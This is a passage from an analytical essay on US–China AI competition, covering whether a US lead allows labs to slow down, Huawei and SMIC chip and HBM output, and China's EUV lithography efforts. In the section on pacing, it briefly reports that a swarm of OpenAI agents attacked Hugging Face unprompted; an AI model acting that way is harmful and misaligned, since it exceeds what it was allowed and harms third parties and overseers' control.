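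Anthropic's main example is its own model Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

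The company is praising its own product here, but the example shows that a lead can matter without bringing lasting dominance. If defenders get a model several months before attackers do, they can repair their software first. This benefit is temporary, but it recurs with each more capable model. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped distillation.

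McGuire doesn't weigh this benefit against the drawbacks of the controls, and Feith mostly denies that losing sales to China is a drawback. Feith argues that American companies should win the rest of the world's markets, and that chips sold to China would help its companies compete there. But Beijing can also retaliate, above all by restricting rare earths, the metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* treats this as the main obstacle to tougher measures.

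### A lead as room for caution

Another reason to want a lead, according to Dario Amodei, is that it would let American labs slow down. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, he accepted the common objection to AI regulation that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. But he said export controls could provide a margin, so that if the United States were two years ahead, its labs might spend six months of that time making their systems safe. He added that the idea might prove futile.

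By September 2026, Amodei thought slowing down was urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, labs were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei wants companies to keep developing AI but take enough time over safety, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they do. He argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

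Amodei argues that the US lead over China limits how far democracies can safely slow down by themselves, but he doesn't claim that the lead would make anyone slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible" to give them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he accordingly asked Washington to sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

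Anthropic adds that a close race discourages caution, because companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. That is plausible, but an American lab's closest rivals are other American labs. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay on the subject, reports his view that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lead over China does not protect an American lab from domestic competition. Amodei knows this, so he wants companies in democracies to coordinate and says that governments will have to help.

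The lead also looks too short for Amodei's plans. He would like a year or two, but he estimates that the United States has a year at most. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap on the share of compute that labs spend on making AI more capable would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of AI progress, by about a year, which would use up the whole lead. Amodei's second essay proposes a smaller measure that would fit within the lead, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

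Lifland, who works with Larsen and Dean at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making AI safe will require slowing its development for many years. No likely lead over China is that long, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. But if China refused, he too would try to slow it down to gain time. He disagrees with Amodei much more about how much time safety requires than about whether a lead would help.

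However, subtracting the slowdown from the lead may be too pessimistic. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs benefit from following American ones. They distil American models, adopt methods that American labs have already proved, and buy training data after it gets cheaper. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs lose some of this help. Suppose that following saves them six months, and American labs hold back each new model for six months longer. Chinese labs would then be learning from models six months older, and the true gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow at all. A slowdown preserves the lead best when American labs keep building new models but delay releasing them. If they also did less research, as Larsen and Dean propose, ChinaTalk expects them to lose a good part of their lead, though probably not all of it.

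Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the promise to slow down later can justify racing indefinitely. One obvious way to widen the lead is recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei wants to restrain. Harithas guesses that the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen, and an official who believed that would hardly feel safe with a one-year lead. Amodei's argument would be much stronger if he said how large a lead he would want before the slowdown begins.

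### Superintelligence or a plateau

Sullivan and Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the value of any lead depends on where AI is going. As Brookings recounts their reasoning, superintelligence would be hard to imitate quickly, so if AI is heading there and China is racing at full speed, Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". The case for such controls is much weaker if AI progress plateaus for a long time.

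Brookings replied in February that progress had already levelled off. It argued that more data and compute were producing only modest gains on some tests, and that the leading models had become hard to tell apart, so companies competed on price and ease of use. It expected future progress to come from useful applications. On that view, the United States was giving up the top end of the world's largest chip market to protect a lead that was no longer worth much.

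Later evidence counts strongly against the claim of a plateau. Mythos Preview came out two months after that claim, and the Firefox team made almost twenty times as many fixes in one month as its monthly average in 2025. The increase partly reflects how hard the team worked, but fixes to real software are better evidence than a test score. By November, according to Freedom Bunker, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Both figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if people think AI is advancing quickly.

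The American frontier has almost certainly kept moving since February, and the gap between American and Chinese models is more independent evidence of this. Chinese labs were about seven months behind, so if the frontier had stopped in February, they should have reached it by September. In December, ChinaTalk still put them six or seven months behind. The gap could also have persisted if Chinese labs had stalled at the same time, but nobody in this debate claims they did.

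That doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. Amodei says that AI can't yet build its own successors without human help, though it may be able to soon. Sullivan and Feldman's case for the tightest controls also depends on the technology being hard to imitate. If Chinese labs can recover half of their compute disadvantage by distillation, imitation hasn't been very hard so far. Unless American labs can prevent distillation, even a perfectly enforced chip ban would give the US only part of the lead that the ban's supporters expect.

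## How many AI chips China can make with the machines it has

McGuire's forecast that China's share of the world's AI computing power will shrink assumes that Chinese factories can't do much better with the machines they already own. SMIC has no EUV machines, but since 2022 it has used its DUV machines to make three generations of 7 nm chips. The number of AI chips China can make this way depends on how many processor dies work and how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) Chinese companies can get to put beside them.

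### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

The finest layers of a chip consist mostly of parallel lines. Engineers measure them by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and half the pitch is roughly the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print in one exposure follows a simple formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the angle of the light and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Engineers can lower k1, but the physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

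The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which they reach by keeping water between the lens and the wafer (hence "immersion"). With k1 at 0.27, close to its minimum, they print a half-pitch of 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or about 39 nm. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but it uses 13.5 nm light, so it prints a half-pitch of about 13 nm at a less demanding k1 of 0.32.

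SMIC's newest process, N+3, needs much finer lines than 39 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, and measured metal lines at a pitch of 32.5 nm. That is a half-pitch of about 16 nm, less than half the smallest half-pitch a DUV machine can print in one exposure.

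SMIC achieves finer pitches through multiple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner worked out the likely sequence for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. The machine first prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which it can easily print. The fab coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place, at a pitch of 64 nm. Repeating these steps gives a pitch of 32 nm.

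This method only makes long, regular stripes. The fab has to cut them in the right places to form a circuit, and the cuts need more exposures. SMIC apparently now exposes some layers up to four times, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. A layer that takes four exposures occupies a DUV machine for about four times as long as one that takes a single exposure, so the same machines produce fewer wafers.

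Alignment also gets harder, because every exposure lands slightly off target. If four exposures are each off by 2 nm at random, the combined error is about 4 nm, a quarter of the width of a 16 nm line, and a cut that far off can damage the neighbouring wire. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that these errors get worse as fabs push multiple patterning further. The extra coating, etching and cleaning steps also ruin some dies. If each step leaves 99.9 percent of them intact, a hundred extra steps ruin nearly a tenth.

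N+3's transistor density is impressive. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* puts it at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 108 million for TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV for several layers. SMIC achieved part of this density by changing the transistor layout, for instance by giving each transistor fewer fins.

But N6 is several generations old. Nvidia's Rubin processors use a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as N+3. The Kirin is also inefficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power phone core does 20 percent more integer arithmetic than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. They blame Huawei's core designs as well as SMIC's process.

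In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights, another firm that takes chips apart, places N+3 in the 7 nm class, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, though people sometimes describe it as a 5 nm process. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be about 20 percent denser. That would bring SMIC close to the 5 nm process TSMC was selling in 2020, and Epoch doesn't expect SMIC to get past that level before the end of the decade.

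### Why AI chips are harder than phone chips

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. The simplest formula for yield is

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so this example assumes 0.15 defects per square centimetre. At that density, a die the size of the Kirin 9030, about 1.4 cm², yields exp(−0.21), or 81 percent. An AI die of 6 cm² from the same production line yields exp(−0.9), or 41 percent, only because it is about four times as big and so more likely to contain a defect.

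TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 works for the Kirin 9030 but isn't viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger and their yields would be low. Epoch illustrates the problem with a higher defect density, at which 70 percent of Kirin dies would work but only 12 percent of 8 cm² dies, about the size of Nvidia's, would.

Neither SMIC nor TSMC publishes its yields on AI chips. Rough industry guesses are about 40 percent for SMIC and 80 percent for TSMC. If both refer to a 6 cm² die, the formula implies about 0.15 defects per square centimetre at SMIC and 0.04 at TSMC. SMIC's process would then be four times as dirty, but it would still get half as many good dies from each wafer. (The formula is a little harsh on AI chips. They contain many identical cores, so a designer can include spares, switch off the broken cores and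 sell the die anyway.)

SMIC makes Huawei's new Ascend 950PR on N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, so "not viable" can't mean that SMIC is unable to make AI chips on that process. Huawei seems to have designed the chip with the yield problem in mind. The 950's two dies measure about 4 cm² each, while the two in the Ascend 910C, many of them made by TSMC, measure about 6.65 cm². Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it now depends much more on SMIC.

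At the illustrative defect density, a wafer gives about 30 good dies of the larger size, enough for 15 chips, or about 79 of the smaller size, enough for 39 chips. Switching to the smaller die increases the working silicon per wafer by about 60 percent, but Huawei has to accept a weaker chip. McGuire points out that on paper the 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C.

Low yields also add little to a chip's cost relative to its price. If a finished wafer costs $20,000 and provides dies for only 15 chips, the dies cost about $1,300 per chip, and Epoch assumes that the better version of the 950 sells for about $20,000. TechInsights is probably right that N+3 would be a commercial failure for AI chips in an open market, but Chinese customers can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips and will pay for a wasteful process if they have no alternative.

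### Whether SMIC has enough wafers

Wasted wafers matter less because SMIC is not short of them. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Epoch's central estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If SMIC made 4 cm² dies for all of them, at two per chip, Huawei would need three million good dies, or about 3,200 wafers a month at the yield in the example. If only one die in ten worked, it would need about 17,500 wafers a month, still less than a third of the forecast capacity. Phones need wafers too, but their dies are small, so forty million Kirin processors a year would take about 9,000 wafers a month.

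SemiAnalysis therefore expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. More recently, Hindustan Times reported that SMIC's capacity was limited and its expansion slow, largely because it has trouble getting high-end tools. Both may be right, since SMIC can have enough wafers for the chips Huawei is able to finish now but not enough for ten times as many. Even if the forecast was twice too high, the calculations above still hold.

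### Memory, the scarcer part

The scarcer component limits how many chips Huawei can finish. If it has dies for 750,000 processors but HBM for only 250,000, it can finish 250,000 and must store the remaining dies. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis predicted roughly this for 2025, with Huawei able to make up to 1.5 million dies but completing only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM.

HBM is hard to make because every part of the stack has to work. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) lists three components: the memory dies, a base die underneath that routes the signals, and the packaging that binds them together. A single HBM chip can have about 3,000 vertical connections, and DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, struggles to make these connections and to stack the layers accurately. Small failure rates compound across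 layers, so if each of eight layers succeeds 96 percent of the time, 72 percent of the stacks work, while at 82 percent per layer only a fifth do.

Those two results are close to the reported difference between the South Korean leader and its Chinese rival, CXMT. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 is usable. South Korean companies began shipping that generation of memory in 2022. DonanımHaber gives a production yield of 25 to 30 percent but adds that some of those chips fail later quality checks, which would explain Hindustan Times's lower figure.

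CXMT is doing no better with the next generation, HBM3E. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites people familiar with the matter who put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, against around 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production before the end of 2026, because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory. Some pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

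Poor yield could also improve quickly. If CXMT raised its yield from 20 to 70 percent, it would get three and a half times as much usable HBM from the same wafers. CXMT is a large company, with three fabs of about 100,000 wafers a month each and more under construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that in the second quarter CXMT had 9.5 percent of the world's revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones.

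But nearly all of that revenue comes from ordinary memory. CXMT made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so moving wafers to HBM, where four stacks in five may fail, means giving up very profitable sales. SemiAnalysis still expects it to increase the wafers it allocates to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

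Until now, foreign memory has filled the gap. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before the American ban took effect. A 910C holds 128 gigabytes, or eight of those stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. Its central estimate of Huawei's output for the year divides up as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
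|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

(The last column counts a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8, which reproduces Epoch's total.)

Half of the chips therefore have no HBM. Huawei can sell them because running a model involves two jobs. First the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. Then it generates the answer piece by piece and has to read its weights from memory again for each piece, so fast memory matters more. Huawei built the 950PR for the first job. It saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it built for the second job and for training.

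Epoch infers that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, because the chip has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and, in a photo that is supposedly of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that a card built on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. If so, someone in China is making far more HBM than anyone has reported. That seems unlikely, since the same article says that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume.

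But if that was still true in November 2026, Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks too high. CXMT was still building its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai at the time. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total for the year would drop by about 14 percent. The 510,000 chips with foreign HBM provide over two-fifths of the computing power in the table, and most of them depend on a stockpile that Huawei can't legally replace.

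### Huawei's next chips

In September 2026 Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, about three quarters of a year early. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the planned specifications, shown here with Nvidia's H200 for comparison:

| Chip | Release | 8-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
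|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,980 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 384 | 38.4 |

If Huawei delivers the 960DT as promised, the chip will match the H200's arithmetic speed and have twice its memory bandwidth, about three years after the H200 appeared. The gap with Nvidia's best chips will also be smaller than earlier forecasts implied. Epoch expected Nvidia's chips to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, which matches the ratio of Rubin's 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second to the 950's 2,000 trillion. The 960DT should reach 4,000 trillion, so Rubin would be about nine times as fast.

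The earlier date doesn't mean China gets more computing power in total. According to Epoch, SMIC will make the 960 on N+3 too, so most of the extra speed has to come from putting more silicon in each package. In Epoch's model, the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory each, less than the version in the table. A 960DT has three times that much memory but does only twice the arithmetic. If HBM limits production, using a given supply of it for 960DTs instead of those 950DTs reduces the total arithmetic by a third.

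Huawei acknowledges it can't make enough chips to meet domestic demand. It raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would be half of Epoch's estimate for 2026.

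Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them together. Its Atlas 950 system can in theory connect 8,192 chips, though the version Huawei showed in July had 1,024. A standard Nvidia rack has 72. Epoch considers networking the area where Huawei is most competitive, and good networking helps a Chinese lab get more out of the chips it has. But large systems use up chips quickly, and McGuire calculated that even on very generous assumptions Huawei could build only about 600 full-size systems by 2027.

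In the longer term, Huawei plans to get round SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, and it reports that stacking fits 54 percent more transistors into each square millimetre of its 2026 Kirin. Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend chip to use the technique before 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

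Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. By Epoch's figures, about half of two-layer stacks of Kirin-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of 8 cm² dies would. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and joining only the good ones. It would still need enough good dies, and the joining can fail.

### Chips, computing power and market share

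Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But the average Nvidia chip is almost seven times as powerful on paper, so Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, equivalent to 880,000 H100s against 23 million. Even at the high end of Epoch's range of uncertainty, the figure is only 6 percent.

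The real difference is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature and gets less out of each chip. On paper, a 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100, but McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that it delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance.

The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million it expects for the United States, according to Feith. A B300 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the Huawei range is roughly 140,000 to 365,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end is less than half of Epoch's estimate. The two estimates may differ because they include different chips. Over 80 percent of Epoch's total comes from chips with no HBM and from 910Cs with foreign HBM.

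McGuire's main forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations falls in between. Huawei would make a million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, giving it under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

Forecasts of chip production have a poor record. McGuire's main forecast was that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025. His generous scenario assumed 800,000, which was twice the highest public estimate and four times the US government's. Epoch now thinks Huawei made about 800,000.

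Such mistakes have much less effect on the estimated share of computing power. In McGuire's generous scenario for 2026, Huawei makes two million chips, twice as many as in his main case, but that is still only 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Doubling production from such a low base adds only a percentage point or two. The gap in production is therefore one of the better-established facts in this debate, even though nobody outside Huawei knows how many chips it makes.

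Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies also design AI processors. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the country's AI computing output, which implies that China would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. But Google and Amazon have their own chips too, so counting every company on both sides doesn't change the ratio much. Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, which puts China at about 3 percent of the American level.

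Chinese chipmakers look much stronger when measured by market share. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to figures from the broker Everbright Securities cited in Hindustan Times. The bank UBS thinks domestic chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

Chinese companies could reach a 90 percent share of processor sales in China without making more chips, so that share alone would not show that China is self-sufficient. Suppose they supply 40 of every 100 processors sold there and foreign companies supply 60. If foreign sales fall to 4 and domestic production stays the same, the domestic share rises to about 90 percent, but China gets less than half as many new processors as before. American controls and Beijing's own limits on imports both raise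 the domestic share by reducing foreign sales.

Domestic production will probably grow, so the actual change should be less bleak. But UBS's forecast is compatible with Epoch's estimate that Huawei's output from Chinese HBM will be around 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Market share helps in judging whether Nvidia is losing its Chinese customers, which was Lutnick's worry, but it is a poor measure of whether Chinese labs have enough chips.

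Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2026 output, counting only chips with Chinese HBM, will have about 0.5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's but 1.4 percent of the memory bandwidth. For 2028, the estimates are about 1 percent and 3.2 percent. Running large models depends more on memory bandwidth than training them does, so Chinese companies may find running them somewhat easier, though they would be far behind on both.

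### After the stockpile

Huawei's output could stall in 2027. Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei can no longer make many 910Cs, which account for nearly two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's estimate of its 2026 output. Epoch expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, barely more than in 2026.

Huawei could add to that by making more chips without HBM or by smuggling memory. Smuggling could help a lot, but Epoch calculates that even if Huawei used ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

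By 2028, more memory will also do less to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT expands. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from about 2.7 times to 9 times, mainly because Nvidia switches to Rubin Ultra, a much faster chip that Epoch assumes will have only 256 gigabytes. By then, Huawei's weaker chips would hold it back almost as much as its shortage of memory.

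Epoch also describes an optimistic case for 2030 in which Chinese companies process two million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Even that would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would still keep China far behind in chip production.

In this scenario, China would produce between half and three-quarters of all the computing power Nvidia is making in 2026. It would reach that level roughly four or five years after Nvidia did, without EUV machines. That is a serious delay, but it falls well short of stopping China. The scenario is rough, and it is more generous than the 1.4 million wafers a month that some analysts expect. It also assumes that Chinese memory makers can get enough machines to fill all the new fabs.

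## Whether China can be denied chipmaking machines, or build its own

China has to import the machines for those fabs or build them itself. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an EUV machine, so China is trying to build one, which would free SMIC from the limits of the older DUV machines. ASML can still sell China some DUV machines, and its engineers maintain the ones already there. Losing those sales and that servicing could reduce what Chinese fabs make now.

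### What an EUV machine has to do

No ordinary lamp or laser produces 13.5 nm light at a useful power, so ASML's machines make it from molten tin. A nozzle shoots droplets of tin through a chamber, up to 50,000 a second, and a powerful laser hits each one. The laser turns the tin into a plasma, a gas so hot (about 200,000 °C) that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light.

Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a near-vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors, which have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflect only about 70 percent of it. After ten reflections about 3 percent is left, so if 250 watts enter the optics, about 7 reach the wafer. With a weaker source, each exposure takes longer and the machine processes fewer wafers an hour.

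The mirrors also need to be smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. The German company Carl Zeiss makes them for ASML and takes months to produce and align them. The mask, which carries the circuit pattern, has to be a mirror too. A very thin membrane called a pellicle keeps dust off it. The wafer needs a light-sensitive coating, called a resist, that reacts to EUV light. Moving stages have to align the mask and wafer to within a few nanometres, many times a minute. Tin debris would soon ruin the mirror nearest the plasma, so ASML's machines clear the debris away with a thin flow of hydrogen.

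An EUV machine has to run day and night, because a fab loses money whenever the machine stops. The Korea Herald reports that each one has more than 100,000 components and typically costs $200 million to $300 million, and that ASML makes only about 70 a year.

### The Shenzhen prototype

China has built a machine that makes EUV light. People familiar with the project told Reuters in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It worked, but it had not yet produced a functioning chip. Jacobs retells the account in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Beijing's official goal is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

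The team includes former ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. About a hundred young engineers take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to reproduce them, while cameras record each step. The project has also used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, many bought at auction. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and is much heavier than ASML's 180-ton machine, partly because the team made it bigger to produce more light.

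The optics seem to be further behind than the light source. An institute in Changchun that leads China's work on mirrors got EUV light through an optical system in early 2025, but one of Reuters' sources said the institute's mirrors were still much less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's. That may explain why a machine can make EUV light for months without printing a chip.

Chinese claims about lithography have often been wrong. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, written before the Reuters report, examines a machine the city of Hangzhou had promoted as a milestone. The machine draws circuits point by point with an electron beam, which is useful for research but far too slow for making chips in volume. CSIS explains that local governments, universities and companies exaggerate because good news brings them recognition and funding from Beijing. It also says rumours of a Chinese 5 nm capability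 had circulated for years and proved false.

This is a weaker reason to doubt the Shenzhen prototype, because the project was secret and the people who described it were not announcing a success to win funding. Their claim was also modest, since a machine that makes light but no chips is roughly what one would expect at an early stage.

### Fifteen watts

CSIS's warning applies better to Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024 by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory. In October 2026 it exhibited an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai, without switching it on. Langdao says the source produces over 15 watts, can run for more than 100 hours without stopping, and is made of 90 percent Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that nobody outside the company has verified these claims. By comparison, ASML introduced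 sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, and its newer ones are considerably stronger.

Even 15 watts probably overstates the source's useful power. ASML measures the light after a mirror has collected and focused it at the entrance to the optics, while Langdao seems to measure it at the plasma. Langdao's own figures support that reading, since a little over 2 percent of its laser's 1,000 watts becomes EUV light, which gives about 20 watts at the plasma. A collecting mirror would lose a good part of that.

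Langdao expects to need another three to five years to commercialise its technology. In the meantime, a weak light source could still help Chinese companies test resists, inspect masks and develop mirrors. They have a lot of this work to do because, according to Tom's Hardware, China hardly has a supply chain for the rest of an EUV machine. Langdao's figures are a poor guide to the prototype in Shenzhen, which may be well ahead. Nobody has reported that prototype's power.

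Korean specialists were sceptical even before Langdao's demonstration. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV expert at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China could manage a single demonstration but was unlikely to develop a machine for volume production within the next decade. He thinks the optics are among the biggest obstacles, and says that controlling stray particles and the hydrogen inside the machine takes decades of know-how. Nikon and Canon, which dominated lithography before ASML, never made EUV work.

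### How long ASML took

ASML took eleven or twelve years to get from a demonstration machine to a commercial one, which is a rough guide to how long that step takes. Its demonstration machines of 2007 had a source of about 10 watts. In 2012 its next machines still got no more than 11 watts from sources made by Cymer, an American company that ASML later bought. Cymer reached about 40 watts in 2013, and the 250-watt sources followed five or six years later.

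At ASML's pace, the Shenzhen prototype of early 2025 would lead to a production machine in 2036 or 2037. That may be too early, because ASML's demonstration machines could already print test patterns. Counting instead from the Chinese machine's first working chips, in 2028 or 2030, gives a date of about 2040.

China could develop an EUV machine faster than ASML did because it knows what works. ASML's first EUV machines made their plasma with an electric discharge, and ASML later switched to lasers. Langdao has gone straight to lasers. The Shenzhen team has people who helped build ASML's machines, and old parts to study. China also doesn't need a machine as good as ASML's. TSMC had no reason to adopt EUV until it was cheaper than multiple patterning, but SMIC can't buy an EUV machine at any price. A machine with a quarter of the power of ASML's would expose roughly a quarter as many wafers,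 and a government that cares little about cost could make up the difference by building four.

China could also be slower than ASML. ASML bought its mirrors, lasers and other parts from the best suppliers in the world, while China has to create most of those suppliers, often several at once. Nikon and Canon had long experience and access to foreign suppliers, and still failed. Copying parts doesn't help much with reliability, because engineers learn why a machine breaks down by running it in a factory for years.

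The first Chinese machine usable in a factory therefore seems more likely to arrive in the early or mid-2030s than by 2030. The first few machines would increase chip output only slightly. The exact date is uncertain because only ASML has succeeded so far, and the evidence on the Shenzhen project comes from a few anonymous people.

### The DUV machines China already has

Until then, Chinese chipmaking depends on DUV machines, and China has bought many of them. Its share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times, then fell slightly. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. IO+ reports that they bought over $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026.

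Another figure in circulation, about 1,400 ASML systems in China, includes every kind of system, even old machines that print only coarse patterns. The figure of 340 probably covers only the better, immersion machines. If at least 170 of those arrived after 2023 and cost $13 billion in total, they cost an average of at most about $76 million each. That is a plausible price for an immersion machine and far too high for the simpler kinds.

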